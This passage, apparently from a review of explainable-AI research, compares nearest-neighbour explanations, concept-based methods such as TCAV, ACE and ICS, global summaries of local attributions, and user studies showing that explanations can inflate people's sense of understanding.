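Showing the nearest cases leaves the reader to compare them with the input. Designers often measure how near two cases are by comparing the network's representations of them. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, took the training images with the label the network had predicted and showed the three nearest to the input. In one example, the network had mistaken a bee-eater for a lorikeet. The three images showed real lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so a reader who knew nothing about birds could see the mistake.

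Examples from other classes can be informative too. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, compared two kinds of example with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a network guesses what it is. Normative examples were other drawings of the object the user had meant to draw. Comparative examples were drawings of other objects that looked like the user's attempt. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the network better. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinion of the network, possibly because they exposed its limitations. These results reflect people's impressions rather than how well they actually understood the network, and examples that expose its limitations may well teach people more.

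Nguyen and colleagues measured how well 320 lay participants could judge whether a network had labelled an image correctly. All participants saw the image, the label and the network's confidence in that label. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw three nearest neighbours or one of three kinds of heatmap, which highlights parts of the image. Two kinds, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation, highlight the regions that most affect the network's answer. The third marked the most conspicuous object without using the network. The researchers had also tried SHAP and integrated gradients, but dropped them after a pilot study because the heatmaps were too noisy to be useful.

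Half of the participants judged labels for everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the other half judged labels for dog breeds. The table, from the appendix to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, shows the percentage of correct labels they accepted and the percentage of wrong labels they rejected when the photographs were unaltered.

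| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet: correct labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: correct labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85.62 | 60.80 | 75.14 | 41.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.14 | 59.38 | 77.85 | 39.47 |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.67 | 60.31 | 79.03 | 32.48 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the network | 83.77 | 60.42 | 71.17 | 46.18 |
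| Three nearest neighbours | 89.28 | 63.33 | 79.56 | 33.01 |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours did best at both tasks, but they caught only 2.5 percentage points more errors than people who saw the confidence score alone. All participants had seen a definition and three random images of the predicted class before each question, so this small gain reflects what the nearest images added beyond random ones. On dogs, neighbours made people accept more labels, both correct and incorrect. The wrong breed often looked almost the same as the right one. When an Eskimo dog was labelled a malamute, for example, three pictures of malamutes seemed to confirm the mistake.

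The overall scores also include photographs that the researchers had altered imperceptibly to make the network fail. On ImageNet, participants who saw neighbours averaged 76.08 per cent, against 72.44 per cent for those who saw confidence alone. Nguyen and colleagues report that neighbours were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the unrelated heatmap, but not confidence alone. On dogs, neighbours significantly reduced the score, from 61.71 to 57.20 per cent. The network mislabelled two thirds of the images in this mix, so someone who rejected every label would have scored 67 per cent, more than any group did on dogs.

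These results depend heavily on how often the network is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated scores for unaltered photographs at their usual frequencies, where most of the network's labels are correct. For dogs, the estimates were 82.88 per cent for people shown neighbours, 76.45 per cent for people shown confidence alone, and 81.14 per cent for a simple rule that accepted any label with a confidence of at least 0.5. Participants' extra willingness to accept labels when shown neighbours hurt them in the experiment but would help them with a network that is usually right, although it would not help them notice its errors.

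Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.67 per cent, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.00 per cent. That agrees with the main result, but 11 people are too few to add much to it.

Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on mushroom picking, where accepting a wrong label can be fatal. For *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (*ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems*), they recruited 501 people for an online game in which players decided which mushrooms to pick with the help of an image classifier. One group saw no explanations. The others saw nearest neighbours, Grad-CAM heatmaps, or heatmaps labelled with concepts such as parts of a mushroom. Nearest neighbours improved people's decisions the most overall.

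In two earlier studies, with 410 online participants and 328 visitors to an art festival, the same team found that neighbours and Grad-CAM together led to more correct decisions. According to *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, most of the festival visitors who talked about the explanations said they had mainly looked at the neighbours. The app in those studies showed the nearest image for each species on the classifier's list of candidates, so users could compare a mushroom with its possible lookalikes, whereas Nguyen and colleagues showed neighbours from the predicted class only. This difference may be one reason neighbours worked better for mushrooms than for dogs, though no experiment has compared the two designs directly.

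The effects in the game varied by mushroom. Explanations were most useful when they looked reassuring and the classifier was right, or looked suspicious and it was wrong. Humer and colleagues selected the images partly to include both kinds, so the average benefit might differ for mushrooms people find in a forest.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that example-based explanations led to better decisions than feature-based ones, and helped people and AI together outperform either alone. Feature-based explanations did not improve participants' decisions and made them rely too much on the AI.

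Bove and colleagues tested "contextualization" by adding three kinds of background information to a SHAP explanation of a car insurance price: how the pricing system worked, why an insurer would consider each feature, and which details, such as the customer's gender, had no effect on the price. They explicitly preferred information from insurance experts to examples from the training data. Because contextualization did not include showing similar cases, the experiment is not evidence for explaining a decision through similar ones.

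The 80 participants, none of them experts in AI or insurance, answered 22 questions about the price of one fictional customer's insurance. Those given the background information averaged 15.90 correct answers, and those given the plain explanation averaged 14.37. The effect on understanding was just short of statistically significant, but the background information did make participants more satisfied.

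Another version of the interface came closer to explaining through similar cases. It showed, for example, what the same customer would pay with a different car, and let users reorder the features. Participants with this version averaged 14.32, no better than those with the plain explanation. Those with both additions averaged 15.05. The interface showed altered copies of one customer, so the experiment doesn't establish whether showing real, similar customers would have helped.

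### When people cannot see the similarity

Two cases can be close together in a network's representation for reasons people cannot see. A refused applicant shown three "similar" applicants may wonder what they have in common and guess wrong. The five data scientists who tried SUBPLEX in one-hour interviews had this difficulty with its map. Some asked where the axes were and what a point's location meant. Most were sceptical of the layout because they knew how such maps are made, but also found it hard to check every feature in each group instead. If professionals need the similarity explained, lay readers probably do too.

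One remedy is to say what the cases share. Krause and colleagues do this by grouping patients for whom the classifier relied on the same named drugs. Another is to let readers test the similarity. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues designed an interface for a network that classifies heart recordings. It shows the nearest recordings individually and in summary, and users can alter the input in medically meaningful ways to see how the output changes. Changing the similarity measure can also help, but it changes which cases the explanation covers.

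Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried a third remedy, choosing examples that are easier to interpret. Their participants judged whether a network had correctly read handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. Ford and Keane used LIME to find the parts of an image that usually matter for each digit, and kept those that also mattered across the class. They built a prototype of each digit by taking the median of every pixel over its training images. They then showed participants the three training images of the predicted digit that differed least from the prototype in the important parts.

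One group of the 98 participants saw these examples and the other saw ordinary nearest neighbours. Each participant judged 36 digits, half of which the network had misread. The new examples raised the proportion of correct judgments from 0.65 to 0.70 and cut the average time per digit from 15.68 to 12.93 seconds. They also made the network's mistakes less convincing to participants, but hardly changed ratings of its correct answers. Every participant saw examples of some kind, so the experiment cannot show whether ordinary neighbours helped or harmed.

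The improvement casts doubt on the view that examples are useful because they are similar to the case being explained. The new examples were farther from the digit in question than ordinary neighbours (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92) and closer to the prototype of the predicted class (4.14 against 5.55). Ford and Keane's formula for ranking the examples uses the class that the network assigned to the digit, but not the digit itself. For people who did not know the script, typical members of the class were more useful than the cases most like the one they had to judge.

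## The case for explaining the class or the whole model

An auditor who has to approve a lender's network wants to know what makes it refuse applicants in general, and whether the reasons include anything unlawful, such as an applicant's sex. A developer about to release the network wants to know much the same thing. Advocates of class-level and global explanations argue that they cannot learn this from any single case.

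*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of heatmaps for two cat photographs, in which the ears are brighter in one than in the other. Neither heatmap shows how much ears matter for recognising cats in general, so the viewer has to look through many pictures and form an overall impression unaided. Explanations of two cases from the same class may also contradict each other. Even Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, agree that one explanation is not enough to judge a whole model.

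Developers look for general explanations. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers who used explanation tools, and all ten relied somewhere in their work on a ranking of features for the whole model.

### Concept vectors and TCAV

An explanation of a whole class needs terms that apply to every member. Pixels are unsuitable because a zebra's stripes are in a different place in every photograph. Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), uses concepts such as "striped", which the user defines by supplying examples.

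To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The network processes both sets, and TCAV records the activations in one hidden layer. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations for striped things from those for random pictures. The concept vector v_C is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

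Next, TCAV takes a photograph x of a zebra and measures how the zebra score would change if the photograph's representation moved slightly in the direction of v_C. This is the conceptual sensitivity

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v_C,

where f(x) is the representation of x in the chosen layer and h computes the zebra score from it. In a layer with only two neurons, the concept vector might be (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient (1, −0.5). The sensitivity is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a slightly more "striped" representation would raise the zebra score.

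The TCAV score is the fraction of the class for which the sensitivity is positive:

TCAV = |{x in X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|,

where X contains all the images labelled "zebra". If 90 out of 100 have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.9. TCAV needs no pictures of other animals in X, because the sensitivity already compares each zebra's score with what it would be after a small change.

Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the linear classifier, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test eliminated the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

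In two widely used image networks, TCAV confirmed that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". The networks had not been trained to recognise women, so an auditor could discover this only by testing a concept outside their labels. Collecting examples need not take long, since 30 pictures per concept were enough for one of the classes.

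Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a task where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image, and varied how often the captions were wrong. To see whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, they tested its accuracy on images without captions. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs. For cucumbers, they relied on the picture more when the training captions were wrong more often. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

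Fifty crowd workers then looked at heatmaps for two of these networks, four images at a time, and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They identified the more important one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This supports the complaint that people cannot easily combine several heatmaps into a conclusion about a class. But none of the workers saw TCAV scores, so the experiment did not test whether people draw better conclusions from those.

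A developer might use the scores to correct a network's mistakes. In a medical example, a network graded the severity of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a relatively high score to aneurysms typical of a more severe grade, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw the result wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

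### Finding concepts without labels

TCAV tests only concepts that somebody has thought of, so an auditor who tests for sex and race will not discover that a network relies on hospital logos. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with ACE (automated concept-based explanation), which extracts candidate concepts from the images of a class.

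ACE cuts each image into segments at three resolutions, to capture textures, parts of objects and whole objects. Ghorbani and colleagues used 50 images per class and cut each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments. ACE enlarges every segment to the network's usual input size and computes the network's representation of it. It then clusters segments with nearby representations, removes outliers and treats each cluster as one concept. Patches of asphalt, for example, form a cluster because they appear in almost every picture of a police van, whereas grass that appears in one picture does not. Finally, ACE computes a TCAV score for each concept. These scores showed that the lettering "Police" was important for police vans and the asphalt was not.

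The most important concept for the basketball class was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them. A heatmap that highlighted a jersey in one photograph could have suggested that jerseys mattered, but would not have shown that they mattered across the class.

People found the concepts coherent. Asked to spot the odd one out among six image segments, 30 participants succeeded 99 per cent of the time with ACE's concepts and 97 per cent with concepts labelled by hand. Naming the concepts was harder. On average, 56 per cent of participants chose the most common word or a synonym, so two readers of the same explanation may describe it differently.

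The network also relied on these concepts. Removing the five most important ones from images it had classified correctly made it misclassify more than 80 per cent of those images. Ghorbani and colleagues then pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras, the network recognised more than 80 per cent of the resulting images. It could recognise a zebra from scattered patches of skin, without the animal's shape.

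*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) combines ACE and TCAV in an interactive tool for people without expertise in AI. The tool shows which concepts different classes share. For instance, white wolves and Samoyed dogs share "white fur", which could explain why a network confuses them. But Huang and colleagues warn that a summary of many decisions can be unfaithful on its own, so their tool also shows how much each concept influenced the decision about a single image.

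### Comparing one image with its class

A concept's TCAV score can be high even if the network hardly uses the concept. Sensitivity is a gradient, which does not show how much of the output a feature accounts for. Integrated gradients was designed to solve this problem. TCAV then keeps only the sign of the sensitivity, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image in the class scores 1, the same as a concept with a large positive effect on every image.

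Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, therefore combine TCAV with integrated gradients. Their measure, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), is

ICS(x) = [(a − a′) · v_C] × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + α(a − a′)) · v_C dα,

where a is the representation of the image and a′ that of a baseline, such as a black image. The part in square brackets is how much more of the concept the image contains than the baseline. The integral is the concept's average effect on the predicted probability along the line from baseline to image. If the image contains 2 more units of "striped" and each unit adds 0.2 on average, the ICS is 0.4. This is a local score for one image, and averaging it over the images of a class gives a class-level score. Unlike the attributions of integrated gradients, the ICS scores of different concepts need not add up to the change in the output.

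Schrouff and colleagues tested both methods on a network they trained to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. The bars were red or green, but colour was independent of orientation, so it could not help the network. The network classified every test image correctly. Its hidden layers still represented colour, so the researchers could compute a concept vector for it. TCAV marked colour as significant in two of the three layers. The ICS of colour was close to zero, while the ICS of orientation was about 50 per cent for vertical bars and −50 per cent for horizontal ones.

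The two methods can lead an auditor to opposite conclusions. For the class "basketball" in a network trained on real photographs, TCAV gave scores of 0.91 to the players' perceived race and 0.85 to their perceived gender, but the ICS of both was indistinguishable from that of meaningless vectors. Schrouff and colleagues rightly add that this does not prove the network is unbiased. By ICS, the ball was the most important of the concepts they tested, whereas ACE had ranked jerseys above it. The two studies used different networks and concept examples, so both rankings may be right. But class-level explanations, like attributions for a single decision, depend on the choice of method.

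Putting local and class-level scores on one scale lets a reader see how a case differs from the rest of its class. Schrouff and colleagues computed ICS for 100 pictures of zebras and compared three of them with the whole distribution. In a picture taken from far away, stripes counted for less than usual and the concept "horse" for more. In a close-up, stripes counted for more than usual. The three pictures were hand-picked, but in a user study, machine learning researchers and practitioners predicted the network's answers best when they had both kinds of score.

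ICS has the weaknesses of both methods it combines, since its results depend on the baseline and on the concepts someone chose to test. When all the scores for an image were near zero, participants in the study wondered whether the network had found no sign of a zebra or whether the list of concepts was incomplete.

### Selecting from many local explanations

Concept methods need access to the network's hidden layers and work best for images. For a table of loan applications, developers more often start from explanations of single decisions and condense them.

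Ribeiro and colleagues select a few explanations for the user to read. Their procedure, submodular pick, starts with a table W that has a row for every case and a column for every feature. The entry W_ij is the absolute weight of feature j in the LIME explanation of case i. Each feature gets an overall importance

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij),

and a set V of cases has the coverage

c(V) = Σ_j I_j × [1 if some case in V gives feature j a non-zero weight, otherwise 0].

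Suppose there are three applicants and every non-zero weight is 1. The explanations for Ann and Ben both include late payments and balances, and Cara's includes late payments and savings. The importances are √3 ≈ 1.73 for late payments, √2 ≈ 1.41 for balances and 1 for savings. Ann's and Ben's explanations tie for the highest coverage, 3.15, so the procedure can pick Ann's first. Ben's would then add nothing and Cara's would add 1, so the reader sees Ann's and Cara's.

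Finding the set of a given size with the best coverage is computationally hard, but repeatedly adding the case that increases coverage most achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage. This is because coverage is submodular, meaning that a case adds less when the set already contains more.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure by asking crowd workers which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. One was the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", and the other was trained on data without many such misleading words. The second was more accurate on new web pages (69.0 per cent against 57.3), although it did worse on the original test posts. The workers saw explanations for six posts, and they chose correctly much more often when submodular pick had selected the posts than when they were chosen at random.

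Submodular pick makes sure that important features appear somewhere in the selection. It does not check whether an explanation that the user reads also describes the cases left out. ExplainReduce, by Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, does check this. It treats each local explanation as a small model g_i, applies it to every other case and records the error. It then chooses a set S of these models, called proxies, so that as many cases as possible have at least one proxy with an error below a tolerance ε:

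C(S, ε) = share of cases j for which min over i in S of ℓ(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)) ≤ ε.

Here ℓ measures the difference between the outputs of the proxy and the original model f. A variant that also rewards a low average error worked best overall.

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on twelve data sets, with neural networks and other models. On the data sets with detailed results, about five proxies imitated the model on new cases roughly as well as 500 local explanations, and sometimes better. In one application, the model distinguished particle jets produced by quarks from those produced by gluons. ExplainReduce condensed 500 explanations into four linear models whose coefficients agreed with physical theory, for example by associating wide jets more with gluons.

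This weakens the claim that a complex model has no short global description. Five linear formulas may be enough where one is not. However, even accurate formulas are of little use for a new case unless the reader can tell which one applies. The coverage measure does not test this, because it uses whichever proxy turns out to fit best. For new cases, Seppäläinen and colleagues use the proxy assigned to the nearest training case, and they acknowledge that ExplainReduce does not try to give each proxy a connected region of the data. On a census data set, a single linear model covered only about 60 per cent of cases, but its average error on new cases was lower than that of the full set of local explanations.

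Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, condense explanations of image classifications into a short list of rules. For each image, they search for minimal sets of segments that keep the network's score at 90 per cent or more of its original value when everything else is blurred. They name the parts in these segments, such as a bird's head and wing, by matching them to a small number of labelled images. Then they repeatedly choose the combination of parts that covers the most images not yet accounted for, and list the share of images that each rule covers. Rathore and Tadepalli point out that these rules do not predict the network's answers, because the same rule may hold for several classes. For example, a head and wing may be enough for the network to recognise a bee-eater, but other birds also have heads and wings.

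### What an average hides

The most common global explanation is simpler than any of these. Popular software takes the attributions of every training case and computes each feature's mean absolute attribution,

A_j = (1/n) Σ_i |φ_ij|,

where φ_ij is the contribution of feature j to the output for case i. It then ranks the features in a bar chart.

Very different patterns can produce bars of the same length. Suppose half the applicants are self-employed and half are employees. Job tenure raises the risk scores of self-employed applicants and lowers those of employees, with contributions measured in percentage points relative to a fixed baseline applicant.

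| Feature | Contributions | Mean absolute | Mean | Range | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan size | +2 for everyone | 2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Job tenure | +2 for half, −2 for half | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Past bankruptcy | +50 for 4 in 100, 0 for the rest | 2 | +2 | 50 | 0 |

In the bar chart, all three features look like steady influences of equal size. It doesn't show that job tenure has opposite effects on the network's output in the two groups, or that bankruptcy is decisive for a few people and irrelevant to everyone else. The ordinary mean is worse for job tenure, because the contributions cancel out and the feature seems not to matter.

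Okeson and colleagues found similar patterns in a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by mean absolute attribution, at 0.73, well above the 0.43 for weekly working hours. Yet capital gains were among the three most important features for only 20 per cent of people, compared with 34 per cent for working hours. Capital losses ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because of a few extreme values.

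Seven of the ten developers took part in a second interview. They first saw the usual ranking and described what a model had learned. They then saw three more rankings, which ordered features by range, by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and by how often a feature was in the top three. Several used the disagreements between rankings as a starting point for debugging. One noticed a group of patients with implausibly low blood pressure, which suggested missing or wrong data.

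The extra rankings also made the developers less sure that they understood the model. One developer no longer knew "which one to trust". Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this effect because the developers had based their first answers on a few features at the top of one chart. Their lower confidence is plausibly an improvement, but the interviews did not measure whether their second answers were more accurate. All seven developers saw the rankings in the same order, and some doubted that they would have time to compare four charts at work.

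With better statistics, a developer could see that job tenure has mixed effects, but not that employment status explains them. To find the role of employment status, the developer has to plot the individual contributions or cluster them into subgroups, as SUBPLEX does.

### When the global explanation is easier to compute

For some explanations with mathematical guarantees, explaining all of a model's decisions is easier than explaining one.

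A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of features that, as long as they keep their values, guarantee the same output whatever happens to the others. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that does this for every possible input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compared how hard it is to find the smallest set of each kind. The global set is easier to find for neural networks and decision trees, under standard assumptions about computation, but harder for linear models. It can be easier partly because a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason, while a single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons.

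Unfortunately, a global sufficient reason often contains nearly every feature, because it must include any feature that makes a difference to even one input. Researchers therefore relax the requirement. Let K be a set of features. Its local relevance for an applicant x is the probability that a random applicant z who matches x on K gets the same decision:

P(f(z) = f(x) | z matches x on K).

Its global relevance is the average of this probability over all applicants x.

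In this example, a network accepts only applicants with high income and low debt, and the four combinations of income and debt are equally common. The table shows the local relevance for a refused applicant with high income and high debt, and the global relevance.

| Features in K | Local relevance for this applicant | Global relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Income | 0.5 | 0.75 |
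| Income and debt | 1 | 1 |

Adding income lowers the local relevance, because three quarters of all applicants are refused but only half of those with high income. An algorithm that adds one feature at a time could easily reject income here, although adding debt next would give a perfect explanation. The global relevance never falls when a feature is added. In this example, adding income raises it by 0.125, and then adding debt raises it by another 0.25.

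In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove that global relevance never falls as features are added to an explanation, and that when features are independent, the gain from adding one never shrinks as the explanation grows. They use these properties to show that a fast algorithm can find a global explanation whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, even for a neural network, provided that a fixed data set stands in for the whole population. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee any bounded approximation for the corresponding local problem.

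In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) extended the positive result beyond a fixed data set. They object that a data set covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so an explanation fitted to it can miss how features interact elsewhere. Their method, which needs only the network's outputs, considers every combination of feature values and looks for the set of at most k features with the highest global relevance.

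The method writes the network's decision as a sum of terms, each of which depends on certain features. In the loan example, let f be +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal, let i be +1 for high income and −1 for low, and let d be +1 for low debt and −1 for high. Then

f = −½ + ½i + ½d + ½id.

Koriche and Bounia prove that the global relevance of K is (1 + W)/2, where W is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that involve no features outside K. For income alone, these are the constant and the term ½i, so W = ¼ + ¼ = ½ and the relevance is 0.75, as in the table. The algorithm estimates the large coefficients by querying the network, discards features with little influence and tries every small set of the remaining features. With high probability, the result is within a chosen margin of the best possible. The running time grows moderately with the number of features in the data but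 steeply with k.

Koriche and Bounia compared their method with a greedy one, which adds the most helpful feature at each step. The greedy method usually failed on artificial problems where several features matter only in combination. On small neural networks trained on five real data sets, their method found the best set of features in 138 of 150 runs and the greedy one in 110. But across all nine data sets, the relevance of the greedy method's sets was never more than 0.018 below the best. The greedy method also took less than a second, while the new method took 4 to 41 minutes to find sets of five features. For ordinary tables of data, the new method's main benefits may be the guarantee and the consistency of its explanations, which were the same every time.

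The explanations are short, but they leave much out. For a network trained on German credit data, the best set of three features was whether the applicant had a checking account, whether the loan's duration exceeded 18, and whether savings were below 100. Two applicants who match on all three still get different decisions about a quarter of the time. The set also does not show which values of these features lead to a refusal.

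The method assumes that features are independent, which is a problem for a network trained on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. The best three features were whether a defendant was over 31, whether they had more than two prior offences, and whether they were under 25. The calculation treats the two age features as unrelated, so the relevance it reports is based partly on impossible cases in which a defendant is both over 31 and under 25.

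## The case that single explanations mislead the people who read them

Advocates of class-level explanations complain that explaining one decision reveals too little about a model. A harsher objection is that readers do not notice how little it reveals, and form beliefs about the model that the explanation does not support. In the earlier loan example, an applicant who read a faithful explanation of one refusal could wrongly expect late payments to count against mortgage holders too.

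### From one word to a rule

In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) make this argument using a film review that a neural network correctly classified as positive. Nobody would infer from one correct answer that the network generally recognises positive reviews, because a coin toss would be right half the time. To support that claim, researchers measure accuracy over many test reviews, and this network classified 97.6 per cent of the positive ones correctly.

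A SHAP explanation of the same prediction gave "memorable" the highest score in the review, 0.48, and gave "for" a score of −0.02. Readers would also be generalising from one case if they concluded from these scores that the network relies on very positive words and ignores words like "for", but developers had nothing like the accuracy figure to check that conclusion against.

Zhou and colleagues argue that people rarely want an explanation for the sake of one input. A developer who sees that a network relied on a hospital's watermark in one X-ray wants to know whether it does so in others. Such questions are common in professional work, but the doctor in the LIME example doesn't need to generalise, having only one diagnosis to judge. Even a refused applicant generalises a little, though, by assuming that the same reasons will apply to the next application.

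The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose is to write the generalisation down as a rule and measure how often it holds. A rule specifies which words it applies to and the range in which it expects their attributions to fall. Let u be a word in a sentence and e(u) its attribution. Let a(u) be 1 if the rule applies to u and 0 otherwise. For a rule that predicts the same range B for every word it covers, the three measures are

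coverage = P(a(u) = 1),

validity = P(e(u) is in B | a(u) = 1),

sharpness = 1 − P(e(v) is in B), where v is any word drawn at random.

Validity alone is not enough, since a rule that allows every possible attribution is always right. Sharpness penalises such vague rules.

The belief about "memorable" becomes the rule that any word more positive than "memorable" has an attribution between 0.48 and 1. The data set's sentiment score for each word determines where the rule applies. The rule applies to 1.6 per cent of words (its coverage) and is right about 3.1 per cent of those (its validity), or about 5 words in 10,000. It is very sharp (99.8 per cent) because attributions above 0.48 are rare.

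Lowering the bottom of the range to −0.01 raises validity to 90.4 per cent, or about 145 of the 160 words. But sharpness falls to 28.6 per cent, which means 71.4 per cent of all words have attributions in the same range, so the rule is now not very informative.

The figure of 3.1 per cent probably overstates how badly readers are misled. Someone who sees an attribution score of 0.48 for "memorable" is more likely to expect very positive words to have positive scores than to expect them all to score at least 0.48. Zhou and colleagues found that about nine in ten of a somewhat larger set of strongly positive words scored at least 0.01, so readers would mostly be right about the direction of the effect, though wrong about its strength.

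The belief that the network ignores words like "for" is less accurate. More than a third of such words had attributions outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05, and their attributions tended to be positive. SHAP measures a word's effect by removing it, and the network gave more negative predictions for the ungrammatical sentences that resulted. Someone who read only one explanation would have had no reason to suspect this.

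Zhou and colleagues then used 300 sentences to write nine rules that together covered every word, which took about three hours with purpose-built software. On 1,910 other sentences the rules were right 89.4 per cent of the time, but attributions picked at random would have fallen within the predicted ranges about 74 per cent of the time. If three hours of systematic work gives such a crude picture, a reader cannot get a good one by glancing at a single explanation. But the rules describe the attributions, so they are only as faithful to the network as SHAP is. Zhou and colleagues also did not test what real readers come to believe.

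### The feeling of understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimate their understanding of how complex things work, and lower their estimate when they have to explain them. One cause is that people who can name the parts of a device mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, suspected that SHAP explanations have a similar effect, because they give each feature a simple score that hides how the features interact.

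Their participants played private lenders on a fictional website. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with colours showing how far each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. They could also load more requests, or invent one and see its predicted risk.

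Forty people from a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. They repeatedly rated their understanding on a scale of 1 to 7, and the averages were as follows.

| When participants rated their understanding | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
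| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63 per cent of the moderated group and 72 per cent of the crowd workers had lowered the rating they gave after exploring the explanations. The lower ratings were justified, since the two groups had correctly answered an average of only 2.85 and 2.66 of the eight questions, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Writing an explanation was enough to lower the moderated group's confidence, but the crowd workers, who spent less time on every task, stayed confident until they saw their results.

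The explanations caused only part of this overconfidence. The crowd workers rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing explanations, and seeing them raised the rating by 0.42. Everyone who took the prediction test had seen explanations, so the explanations may have improved people's understanding as well as inflating their sense of it.

Six participants thought aloud, giving some idea of how they generalised. One looked for "global heuristics that always apply". Another decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, then found a case that contradicted this. Some remembered striking combinations, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high-risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected the prediction. When a feature's effect changed direction, some called the model illogical. Chromik and colleagues conclude that participants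 understood the individual explanations but had trouble judging how typical those explanations were.

People who cannot tell how much they have understood may also fail to notice when an explanation is empty. Psychologists call an explanation placebic if it has the form of a reason but adds no information. Ellen Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, when they found that people sometimes accept uninformative reasons for small requests. Shymanski cites a 2019 study in which placebic explanations raised trust in a recommendation system as much as real ones did.

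In December 2025 Shymanski reported an experiment that measured learning as well as satisfaction. Its 189 participants, in three equal groups, chose the best ages for hypothetical people to claim Social Security, the American public pension. In ten practice cases, everyone saw the correct answers. One group also received placebic explanations, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. Another group received useful explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. All three groups then did ten more cases without help.

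| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

Useful explanations led to significantly smaller errors than placebic ones. Their advantage over no explanations was not quite significant for errors (p = 0.073), but it was significant for the bonuses participants earned for accuracy. Placebic explanations were no better than none. Yet participants were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were useful or placebic.

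These results suggest that explanations should not be judged by how satisfied readers are, but they are not evidence against explaining single cases. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and a pension calculator, not a neural network, produced the correct answers. Each useful explanation covered one person but still helped readers with new cases, probably because it gave a reason that also applied to other people. With a list of attributions, readers have to work out any such reason themselves.

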